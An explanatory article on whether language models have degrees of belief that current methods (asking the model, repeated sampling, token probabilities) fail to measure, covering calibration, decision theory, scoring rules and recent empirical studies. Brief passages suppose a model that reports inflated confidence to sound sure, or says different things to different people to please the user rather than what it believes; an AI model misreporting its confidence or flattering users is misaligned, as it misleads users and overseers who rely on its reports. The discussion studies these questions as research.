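# Whether language models can have beliefs that no current method reliably measures

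## What the sceptical claim says

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers who test these models often want to know both whether an answer is right and how sure the model was. Several techniques produce a number for how sure it was, and many researchers take that number to be the model's degree of belief. Sceptics argue that a model might have degrees of belief that none of the numbers in use measure.

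*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024), the paper that set out the sceptical claim, describes three ways to estimate how confident a model is that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is, and an imaginary model might reply "75%". She can ask it "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times, in separate runs, and count the runs that name Fincher, which might be 95. Or she can give it the statement, ask for "True" or "False", and look up the probability that the network assigns to "True" before it writes anything, which might be 60%. Which of these three numbers, if any, is the model's degree of belief?

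Real models show the same kind of gap. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured the confidence of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in its answers to samples of 200 questions. The table gives the averages for prompts that contained only the question, with no supporting evidence. Accuracy varies a little within each row because each technique was run separately.

| Questions | Asking the model | Repeated sampling | Token probability | Share of answers correct |
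|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.915 | 0.845 | 0.837 | about 0.94 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.925 | 0.872 | 0.621 | 0.69 to 0.73 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.924 | 0.506 | 0.354 | 0.24 to 0.30 |

The three numbers are within eight points of each other on trivia but span 57 points on word problems. The figure GPT-4o gives when asked hardly changes from one collection to the next, although the share of right answers drops from 94% to about a quarter.

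Later tests point the same way, with some exceptions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that answered 16% to 29% of a set of ten-choice exam questions correctly stated a confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities on the same questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, over two turns of a conversation. In one test, on 172 of 200 items, the probability of its answer rose but its stated confidence did not. Other models did not repeat the pattern, and one moved the opposite way, so the gap between the two signals is not a fixed feature of language models.

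### How a model produces text

The techniques examine different stages of how a model produces text. A model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them based on the surrounding tokens. The numbers computed in this process are the model's *activations*. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. A token's *output probability* is the probability the model assigns to it coming next, given the text so far.

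The program then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it may pick "David". It appends "David" to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and may now get "Fincher". It produces essays this way, and also the reply "75%". A second run on the same prompt can give a different result, and users can change the settings for the random choice.

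The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the network's weights until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that the resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on sample conversations and on human rankings of answers turns it into a chatbot. The rankings favour honesty, among other things, but the people who rank answers see only the text, so they cannot compare "75%" with anything inside the network.

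### Credences and readings of them

A *proposition* is the claim a sentence expresses. "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "The director of Fight Club was Fincher" express the same proposition in different words. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The distinction between sentences and propositions matters because output probabilities belong to strings of tokens. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the example of someone who thinks that a vaccine will probably work. This person has confidence in something about the vaccine, but none in particular about the word "vaccine".

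An *elicitation method* is any procedure that takes a model's outputs or internal states and returns an estimate of its credence. The details vary more than the usual labels suggest. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer, forbids any reasoning, and asks for one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each of which stands for a tenth of the scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a mixture of asking and reading probabilities. The model's output begins with "0.", and the researchers take the probability P(d) of each digit *d* that might follow:

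c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), summed over the digits 0 to 9.

If all the probability is on 7, the confidence *c* is 0.75. The paper calls *c* "token probability", but other researchers use that name for the probability of the answer itself, so two studies can both report token probabilities and have measured different things.

A method *tracks* a credence if a different credence would have produced a different reading. If the model had been less sure about Fincher, a tracking method would have given a lower number. A gauge stuck at 75 doesn't track what it measures, even though it is sometimes right.

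Most published tests measure something else, namely *calibration*. Stated probabilities are calibrated if, of the claims given 80%, 80% are true, and so on for every other value. In symbols, following Lin and colleagues:

Pr(answer correct | stated probability = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

This formula has no term for belief. Calibration is a relation between the numbers and the world, whereas tracking is a relation between the numbers and the model's state, so the numbers can have either property without the other.

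Calibration without tracking is easy to get. When Lin and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to smaller models, the models failed so often that 0% confidence in every answer would have been reasonably calibrated. The researchers also described a less trivial case, in which a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. For example, a chatbot trained on the writings of careful forecasters might produce "75%" because such a forecaster would write it there.

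"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" argues that its model, a version of GPT-3 trained further to state its confidence in arithmetic answers, was unlikely to be copying human expressions of doubt. GPT-3 fails at different problems from people, so those expressions would be a poor guide to its errors. This is a good reply to the worry about copying humans, but a weaker one to the worry that the model only learned which types of problem GPT-3 is bad at, as an outsider could from a table of results. The training label for each answer was GPT-3's average success on that type of problem, so even "10 × 10 = 100" might carry a low label because GPT-3 does poorly on most two-digit multiplication. A model could learn the weak problem types from such labels and state low confidence on them.

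Lin and colleagues ruled out some shortcuts, such as going by the size of the numbers, and found signs that the skill draws on internal representations formed before the extra training. Transfer to new kinds of problem was mixed. On problems with several right answers, the model's squared error was 22.0, compared with 34.1 for a constant guess fitted to the training problems. On multiplication and division, the model's error was 15.5, slightly worse than the constant guess's 15.3.

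A method can also track a model's credence without being calibrated. A method that always read 20 points too high would track the credence but fail a calibration test. A flawless method would also fail if the model itself were overconfident. GPT-4o's stated confidence of 0.92 on word problems might accurately report a badly mistaken confidence, or it might be a habit of speech with no link to any belief, and the calibration score would be the same in both cases.

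Calibration also doesn't show which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons with conflicting results on whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated, and shows that the ranking can change with how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical.

Two other metrics recur in this literature. *AUROC* is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (a right answer, say) above a random negative one. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of a classifier's accuracy on the positive cases and its accuracy on the negative cases. Guessing gives 0.5 on both, and 1 is perfect. Both need labels that mark the positive cases. When the labels record which answers are true, a high result shows that a number separates true answers from false ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning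 Models*, extra training raised the AUROC of the digit method from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar kinds of question. This makes the number more useful, but the model may have learned either to report its credence or just to produce a better predictor of its own success.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street, of Google Research, ask what scientists mean when they attribute credences (degrees of belief) to language models, whether such credences exist, and whether the scientists' methods can detect them.

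Keeling and Street hold that scientists generally speak literally when they attribute confidence to language models. A sentence such as "the model is 75% confident" looks like a description of a mental state, and scientists back it with measurements, which suggests that they think there is a fact to measure. Keeling and Street deny that "confidence" is shorthand for output probabilities, because an output probability concerns which token comes next, while scientists attribute confidence in propositions of every sort. They also deny that scientists want only a useful signal, which can be tuned until it matches the rate of right answers, because the stated purpose of much of the work is to build honest models that report their own states faithfully. Lin and colleagues would have no reason to warn about imitation if they wanted only well-matched numbers.

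The argument applies to the papers that Keeling and Street quote, though they allow that some scientists may speak loosely. An engineer who only needs to flag wrong answers can use any of the three numbers if it works for that purpose, and the scepticism does not apply to her.

The sceptics find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, understood as real inner states that help to explain behaviour, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. For now they give no weight to a model's own reports, since training on human text could produce those reports whether or not the model has credences. Better evidence comes from *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, here the truth of a sentence, from a model's activations. Probes for truth do better than chance, so the activations carry information about what is true. However, a state can carry such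 information without being a belief, and a belief need not come in degrees.

The sceptical claim concerns the reliability of existing techniques for attributing credences to models. Keeling and Street call it "a distinct possibility" that, even if models have credences, attributions based on these techniques are generally false. They do not assert that the attributions are false or say how probable this is. They judge reported confidence unreliable. They allow that answer frequencies might reveal credences under the right settings, though nobody has explained why they should. They find it at best unclear how to get from output probabilities to credences. Millière and Buckner attribute a stronger position to them than the 2024 text states, namely that all three methods are unreliable and that the last faces an "intractable" problem.

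The word "false" also needs some care. If a model's credence is 0.72, then "the model is 75% confident" is strictly false, but few people would mind. The serious failure is a measurement that is far off, or one that would have been the same even if the credence had been different. Keeling and Street mean this kind of failure when they say that the techniques may not be "truth-tracking".

Their case covers only three methods. In a footnote, they set aside techniques for finding representations of truth inside the network. They use probes as evidence that credences may exist, but never assess them as a way to measure credences. They also don't assess whether credences can be inferred from a model's choices, because the scientists they discuss don't offer choices as evidence. Anyone who says that *no* current method reliably measures what a model believes therefore needs further arguments about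 probes and choices.

### Four theses that are easy to confuse

A sceptic can deny that models have credences at all. On this view, "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed Fight Club" is untrue whichever method is used, and there is no credence that a method could fail to measure. Millière and Buckner describe the default sceptical view as holding that talk of a model's beliefs is a category error that comes from seeing human traits in machines. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned early on against using "knows" and "believes" loosely. Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call sceptics about model minds "deflationists" and those who accept at least some attributions "inflationists".

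Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a related view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model lacks the intentions that would give its words literal meaning. If they are right, a model that replies "75%" reports nothing, though the network might still have graded inner states.

The thesis of *missed credences* is that language models have credences, but current methods fail to track them. Deflationists deny that models have credences. The thesis is about current technology, so a better method would make it out of date. Keeling and Street do not assert it, since they leave open whether models have credences and say only that current methods may fail to track them.

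A much stronger thesis is that models have credences that no possible method could measure. Keeling and Street's arguments don't support it, and they leave room for someone to explain why answer frequencies should reveal credences. The thesis is also hard to motivate, because researchers with full access to a model can read and change every activation and rerun the same input as often as they like, which nobody can do with a human brain. It isn't absurd, since researchers could know the value of every activation without knowing what the activations represent. But a defender would have to say what stays hidden after every such experiment.

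Finally, there may be no fact about exactly how confident a model is. It could have states that resemble beliefs, while nothing about it settles whether its credence about Fincher is 0.6 or 0.95. In that case, a better instrument would not help. This view has some support from the fact that models' outputs shift with the wording of a prompt, which Millière and Buckner report as a challenge to the idea that models have stable belief-like states.

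GPT-4o's three figures for word problems, 0.92, 0.51 and 0.35, fit all four theses, but they also fit the unsceptical view that only one of the three methods works. Agreement between the figures would have proved little, because stated percentages, repeated answers and token probabilities are all derived from the same output probabilities and can share the same distortion.

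## Whether a credence can exist that current methods miss

Whether a method can miss a credence depends on what a credence is. A method can miss a state inside the model, but if a credence is only a pattern in how the model answers and chooses, a full record of those answers and choices may leave nothing to miss. Philosophers have defended both views about human credences, as well as several positions in between.

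### Credences as inner states

*Mentalists* hold that credences are real mental states that, together with *utilities* (the values people place on outcomes), cause people's actions. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she is fairly confident of rain and dislikes getting wet. Keeling and Street read researchers' claims about models this way, partly because some researchers write that a model's confidence gives insight into its processing, which a mere summary of its choices would not do.

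Keeling and Street suggest that the simplest explanation of how a program could have the same kind of mental state as a person is *functionalism*. This view identifies a mental state by its role, meaning what produces it and what it causes in combination with other states. If the relevant roles are computational, neurons and computer chips can both realise a credence. Someone can accept this about credences and still deny that models have experiences.

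On this account, a method can easily miss a credence. Suppose a network has a state with the value 0.72 for the claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The state governs whether the model repeats the claim, relies on it in later reasoning and gives it up when a user objects. When asked how confident it is, the model replies "75%", but that reply might come from other parts of the network, which training has shaped to produce the percentages people usually give. The state could then fall to 0.3 without changing the reply.

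For a functionalist, however, a state with no effect on what the model computes or writes is not a credence, because it has no role. Functionalism therefore supports the possibility of credences that current methods miss, but gives little support to the possibility of credences that every possible experiment would miss.

Finding the right state is harder than defining it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common procedure in which researchers list the functions that common sense assigns to beliefs, desires and intentions, then check which attitude's functions a candidate state in the network fulfils. The paper argues that "ecological worries" undermine this use of interpretability tools in paradigm cases. It concludes, as its title indicates, that studying a model's internals still requires behavioural evidence.

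Functionalists also disagree about which role makes a state a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several versions of functionalism to *language agents*, programs that use a language model to plan and act. If the role consists only of behavioural and cognitive dispositions, such agents can have beliefs. *Psychofunctionalists*, who define the role using the scientific psychology of humans, may not accept this because the agents are built so differently from people. So two researchers could agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it has credences.

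On another view, a credence is a thought *about* probability. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends a version on which every credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports a proposition. In a standard objection, Amy is waiting for a parcel, and a well-informed mathematician has told her that it arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy knows this evidence is conclusive, so the probability it gives is either 0 or 1, but she can't tell which. She may reasonably be about 50% confident that the parcel arrived, without believing that the evidence makes it 50% probable. Lennertz replies that one can *accept* a probability as a guide to action without believing it is correct.

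The same ambiguity affects questions to a model. When a researcher asks how probable it is that 347 × 28 = 9,716, the model could estimate either the support that the laws of arithmetic give the equation, which is complete, or its confidence in its own calculation. A method designed to measure one of these can miss the other.

### Credences as patterns of choice

The *behaviourist* reading of decision theory defines credences by choices, without appeal to inner states. For example, someone might be offered a choice between a bet that pays a dollar if Fincher directed *Fight Club* and a bet that pays a dollar if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If she prefers the film bet when the urn holds 74 red balls and the urn bet when it holds 76, her credence that Fincher directed the film is about 0.75.

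The statistician Leonard Savage showed that preferences can fix credences without any urn. In his theory, as Keeling and Street summarise it, an *act* assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent has preferences among acts. The axiom of *transitivity* requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, implies that states in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. If the agent's preferences satisfy all the theory's axioms, there is exactly one credence function on which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utilities are also fixed, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

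For a behaviourist, an agent's credences are just the function that Savage's theorem derives from its preferences. A researcher can still miss them by recording too few choices, or by recording stated percentages instead of choices, but no credence stays hidden once she knows every preference. If a model's preferences break the axioms, the theorem supplies no credence function, so the model has no credences in this sense, rather than hidden ones.

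Savage's uniqueness result relies on an assumption that matters a great deal here: a prize must be worth the same to the agent whichever state of the world obtains. Compare two agents who bet on a proposition P. Ada has a credence of 0.8 in P and values a dollar equally whether P is true or false. Ben has a credence of 0.5 but values a dollar four times as much if P is true. For a bet that pays *a* dollars if P is true and *b* dollars if it is false, their expected utilities are:

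Ada: 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*

Ben: 0.5 × 4*a* + 0.5*b* = 2*a* + 0.5*b*

Ben's total is always 2.5 times Ada's, so the two rank all such bets in the same order. A mentalist will say that Ada and Ben have different credences, which no series of bets on P can reveal, while a behaviourist will say that the supposed difference comes only from how we have described them. We can usually assume that a dollar is worth about the same to a person whether or not P is true. Nobody knows whether a comparable assumption holds for a language model.

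### Betting on human beliefs

In 1926, before Savage, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is roughly how far a person is prepared to act on it. He thought that measuring belief by the lowest odds someone will accept was fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy or dislike gambling for its own sake. He also worried that offering a bet might change the opinion it was meant to measure, much as a charge used to measure an electric field can disturb the field. Later writers often treat Ramsey as a thoroughgoing behaviourist, but Lennertz doubts that he was one, since he may have thought of credences as real mental states and used behaviour to characterise them.

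*The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (Eriksson and Rabinowicz, 2013) describes a related problem, in which the bet affects whether the proposition is true. Suppose Ann is 90% confident that she will be asleep by midnight. A thousand-dollar bet on it would keep her awake, so she refuses odds that her confidence would justify. Her betting rate reflects how likely she is to fall asleep *given the bet*, which differs from her credence that she will fall asleep. Both kinds of interference can affect bets with a language model. The offer becomes part of the prompt, so it may change what the model believes. If the bet is about whether the model will answer the next question correctly, it may also change the answer.

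In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek gave a more radical example, a Zen monk so completely at peace that he has no preferences. He can still be more confident of one thing than another, but no bet attracts him, so he would have no credences if a credence were a disposition to bet. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that philosophers should treat "degree of belief" as a basic concept rather than define it through preferences. A functionalist can resist that conclusion by saying that the monk's states count as credences because states of the same kind guide choices in ordinary people.

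The monk is a human example of a credence that a respected method misses. A researcher could still discover that credence by asking him about the weather, so he isn't an example of one that every method misses. She would trust his answer because he speaks the same language as other people and has a similar brain, which she can't take for granted with a language model.

### Paying for an honest report

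Economists have a more refined technique than bets, which is to ask a person for her credence and pay her according to a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, someone who wants to maximise her expected payment does best by reporting her actual credence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the *Brier score*. A person who reports *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. The table shows the expected payments for someone with a credence of 0.75.

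| Report | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 |
| 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.8125 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.0975 | 0.7725 |
| 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7500 |

The honest report pays best, and a little algebra shows why. For a credence *c*, the expected payment is:

*c* × [1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *c*) × [1 − *x*²] = 1 − *c*(1 − *c*) − (*x* − *c*)²

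The report affects only the last term, the squared distance between report and credence, which lowers the expected payment unless the two are equal. Simpler payments lack this property. If the person received *x* dollars when the proposition was true and 1 − *x* when it was false, someone with a credence of 0.75 would expect to earn $0.625 by reporting it honestly and $0.75 by claiming to be certain.

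All of this assumes that the person reporting wants the money and wants nothing else that depends on the report. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the payment, and that it might not care about money even if it had a bank account. Replacing dollars with points doesn't help unless the model values points. Other preferences can also distort the report. Suppose a model values the Brier payment but also values sounding confident, by an amount equal to 0.4*x*. Its best report is then *c* + 0.2. With a credence of 0.75, it reports 0.95, the same as a model with a credence of 0.95 that cares only about the payment.

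Developers can instead use the score as a training signal, which doesn't require the model to want anything. But the score, like a calibration test, compares reports only with the facts, so training on it rewards any computation that predicts those facts well.

### Credences as the best reading of behaviour

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does (Lederman and Mahowald, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, 2024). They don't look for a particular inner state, and they consider behaviour other than choices between bets. Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), as quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), also includes rationality in the hypothesis, so that the system's actions must be predicted well enough by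 supposing that it is rational and has the beliefs and desires in question.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) stress in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this view, beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. The reply "75%" makes sense if a model has a credence of 0.75 and wants to be accurate, but it makes equal sense if the model has a credence of 0.95 and wants to seem modest. Further behaviour could decide between the two. A modest model should also understate its confidence on other topics, and it should act on its higher credence when modesty is irrelevant, such as when it decides whether to look up the answer.

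For interpretationists, a belief exists only if attributing it would improve some prediction of what the system might do, so every belief must make a difference to some possible behaviour. But researchers can easily miss a belief if they haven't sampled the relevant behaviour. Keeling and Street's three methods use replies to one or two questions about a single proposition, whereas interpretationists consider everything the model would do across a vast range of prompts and tasks. An interpretation that fits a few replies may predict the model's other behaviour badly.

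The philosopher David Lewis allowed the interpreter far more evidence. In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", the interpreter works out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from the complete physical facts about him. For a model, those facts would include every weight and activation. On Lewis's approach, researchers already have the data to find a missed credence but don't know how to interpret the data.

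*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. A disposition can exist without showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and philosophers say that the foam *masks* its fragility. Training could similarly mask a credence. Suppose developers teach a chatbot to answer every question about its confidence with "I can't be certain". If the chatbot still relies on some claims and double-checks others, it has kept its credences and only stopped putting them into words. If the training also changed what it relies on and what it checks, then on this account its credences have changed too. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by testing behaviour that the training did not target.

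### Whether models have credences at all

Current methods can miss a credence only if it exists, and on every account discussed so far, the claim that it exists is a substantial one. The usual argument for that claim is an *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain what we observe. Keeling and Street consider a model that moves through a simulated environment with typed commands such as "move left" and afterwards describes the layout. Perhaps it can do this because it has degrees of confidence about where things are.

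Keeling and Street think this conclusion is premature, because statistical patterns in language might be enough for the task. Herrmann and Levinstein argue against treating prediction and belief as mutually exclusive. Training a network to predict words doesn't determine how it predicts them, and tracking what is true may be a useful way to do it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth about some things in the process. This rebuts an argument against models having beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have them.

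Stronger evidence comes from inside networks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In another test, researchers excluded from training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model still played those games as well as the others. Memorisation can't easily explain this result, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world.

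A model can represent something without having a credence about it, however. The moves in an Othello game fully determine the position, so a perfect player has nothing to be uncertain about. Keeling and Street similarly point out that a probe for truth would also beat chance if the model had *desires* whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. An experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), which Goldstein and Levinstein cite, comes closer to showing credence. The researchers trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process. An ideal observer of such a sequence would assign a probability to each state the process might be in, and the networks' activations had the geometric arrangement that theory predicts for these probabilities. The result is good evidence that a network can represent graded uncertainty, but the sequences were artificial, so it is much weaker evidence about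 a chatbot's opinion on who directed a film.

Lederman and Mahowald add an argument based on new names. A model can produce a new name and use it to refer to something, although no human text has used the name that way. If models only pass on human writing, as a library does, it is unclear how the name gets its reference. They point out that beliefs, desires and intentions in the model would explain it, and that interpretationists can accept these without crediting the model with consciousness or intelligence. But the attitudes required are fairly coarse, since an intention to name a thing doesn't imply a precise credence, such as 0.72, about anything.

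Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a much bolder position in 2025. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the argument as direct: ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and whatever does these things has beliefs and desires. The argument doesn't require settling on a theory of belief. Its weak point is the premise that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, because a deflationist will say that it only produces text which *we* can use as an answer. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that ChatGPT has beliefs, and a further argument is needed to show that it has degrees of belief.

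Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that language models have beliefs. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, they call instability potentially the most serious threat, because small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that no single set of goals seems to explain it. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it does not always say what it believes. The second reply explains instability by assuming that the model has hidden beliefs, so it would need independent support before it could count as evidence that such beliefs exist.

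Behavioural evidence has also grown. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that models do no long-term planning and have little behaviour to study. By 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein pointed to coding agents that break a task into parts, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs about the code. However, its goals come from the user's instructions, and it typically starts each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the question as open.

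Coding agents could provide evidence for *degrees* of belief, which the other arguments lack. If an agent checked a file more often as its evidence about the file weakened, and took greater risks as that evidence improved, its behavior would be hard to explain without something that comes in degrees. There would be no reason to attribute more than plain belief to an agent that only ever relied on a claim or ignored it.

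### When there is no exact fact

Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how the concept of belief applies to them. This is a serious alternative to hidden belief because it also explains why three methods gave conflicting figures for GPT-4o's confidence. GPT-4o may have no true level of confidence for them to measure.

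Each account of belief allows that a model may have no single correct credence. For an interpretationist, if credences of 0.6 and 0.8 predict the model's behaviour equally well, neither is more correct than the other. For a functionalist, one state might drive the model's answers, another its stated confidence and a third its decisions to look things up, with none of them playing the whole role of a credence. Each method might then measure a real state accurately, but it would be a mistake to call any of these states *the* model's credence.

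The sceptical worry remains even if a model's credence is slightly indeterminate. Few people have a credence of exactly 0.7213 that it will rain on a given day next month, but they can still have an opinion about it. If the facts about a model determine only that its credence lies between 0.7 and 0.8, a reading of 0.2 is still wrong. The worry goes away only if the range of indeterminacy is wide enough to include the conflicting readings.

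If there is a definite credence behind the readings, correcting for known distortions should bring them closer together, and one number should predict many kinds of response. Otherwise, the readings should stay apart however carefully researchers collect them. Smolin and Wilder report that a single inferred number predicts varied responses well in the most capable models they tested and much less well in weaker ones. Some models may therefore have a definite credence that current methods miss, while others may not have one.

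The answer may also depend on what has the belief. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right that each conversation might create a separate agent, GPT-4o could have a definite level of confidence at a given point in one conversation but no definite level in general. An average over 200 questions, each asked in a fresh session, would then not estimate any single agent's credence.

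## Asking the model how confident it is

The simplest way to find out how sure a model is of an answer is to ask it. This needs only the text interface, so it works even on chatbots whose developers hide the output probabilities.

A researcher asks the model a question and asks how confident it is in its answer, either in the same prompt or in a second one that repeats the answer. She also specifies a scale, which can be a decimal from 0 to 1, a percentage or a list of labels. A script then finds the number or label in the model's sampled reply and records it as the model's *reported confidence*.

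Even the last step, reading the number from the model's reply, can fail. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 500 sentiment questions. With one wording of the task, a script could read a number in only 0.2% of the replies. With most other wordings, it could read between 29% and 100%, depending on the task. An average over the readable replies can therefore leave out much of the data.

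### Random variation in the reply

Keeling and Street object that the program draws the reply at random. The same model might reply "75%" on one run and "90%" on the next, although nothing inside it has changed. They argue that even if the model has a credence, chance determines whether the reply matches it, so a reported confidence cannot directly indicate a credence. Letting the model reason before it replies doesn't help, because the final number is still one of several it could have given.

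This is a good reason to distrust a single reply, but a noisy instrument can still track what it measures. Suppose a model's replies scatter around its credence with a standard deviation of 10 points, and its credences in two claims are 0.6 and 0.8. One reply about each claim would put them in the right order about 92% of the time. The average of 25 replies has a standard deviation of only 2 points, so averages would almost never reverse the order. In general, we can write a reply as

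*R* = *f*(*c*) + noise,

where *c* is the credence and *f*(*c*) is the average reply of a model with that credence. Averaging many replies removes the noise and leaves *f*(*c*). The method tracks the credence on average if *f*(*c*) changes when *c* changes.

Keeling and Street think that if a model were asked for its confidence 100 times and mostly gave figures from 93% to 97%, with 95% the most common, one could plausibly infer that its credence is around 95%. They suggest that people are similar, since a person's credence may make her likely to report a number near it without determining exactly which one.

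Researchers can also remove the noise entirely by making the program always choose the most probable token, or by reading the probabilities of the possible replies instead of drawing one. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) uses the second method, averaging the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the probability of each as the model's next token. These techniques would solve the problem if it were mainly chance. The more serious possibility is that *f* is flat, or that it depends on something other than the credence. If the replies average 75 whatever the credence, collecting a thousand of them gives a precise figure that doesn't measure the credence.

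### Imitation

A model trained on human text could learn which numbers people attach to which kinds of claim and repeat them, without drawing on any state of its own. Keeling and Street use this point to argue against treating reports as evidence that credences exist. It is equally a problem for measurement, because *f* might then depend on the topic and tone of a question rather than on the model's credence.

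Under the imitation hypothesis, a model copies what people would say about a question, so its confidence reports should depend on little besides the question. Two models that know different things should then report similar confidence on the same question, and a model's reports should not help anyone predict its later behaviour better than they could from the question alone.

Imitation and tracking can also occur together. For example, a child learns the phrase "I'm pretty sure" from other people and then uses it to describe her own state. Models learned the vocabulary of confidence from human text, but it is an open question whether something like a credence determines which word or number a model chooses.

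### Predicting right answers

Most studies of reported confidence ask whether it separates right answers from wrong ones, and three preprints from 2026 gave very different results.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 TriviaQA questions, asking for an answer and a confidence in the same reply. It excluded one question whose official answer was disputed. On the other 99, reported confidence had a close to perfect AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet.

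These figures rest on very few errors, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. Each DeepSeek error accounts for a ninth of the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the score by 0.11. The researchers also checked by hand every answer the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the official answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly said eight. Without that check, a confident right answer would have counted as overconfidence.

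Mason and Anand (2026) report the opposite pattern in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 200 questions. Half the questions had no correct answer because they were about unknowable events or invented people, diseases and papers. When they asked the models "How confident are you in this answer?", the AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Confidence was highest when the models made up plausible falsehoods. However, the paper states this result briefly, with no table, scale or margins of error.

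It is also unclear what the 0.28 to 0.36 measures. Mason and Anand describe it as a relation between confidence and accuracy, but their main analysis scores signals by how well they separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If they scored reported confidence the same way, a model that correctly and confidently replied that a syndrome doesn't exist would have made the result look worse.

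*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) falls in between. The table shows the paper's results for four models that answered without first writing out their reasoning.

| Study | Questions | Share of answers correct | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 99 trivia questions | 91% and 92% | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Kumaran | 2,000 factual and 500 science and maths questions, all multiple-choice | 29% to 65% | 0.51 to 0.68 |
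| Mason and Anand | 200 questions, half with no correct answer | about 76% | 0.28 to 0.36 |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The two commercial models could answer most of the trivia questions, so a model could have scored well by lowering its confidence only on obscure ones. Mason and Anand made many of their questions sound ordinary even though they had no answer. A model that reported high confidence whenever a question sounded familiar would do well on the trivia and badly on the unanswerable questions. The models also differed in size, and the researchers asked for confidence in different ways, so nobody can tell from these studies how much each difference mattered.

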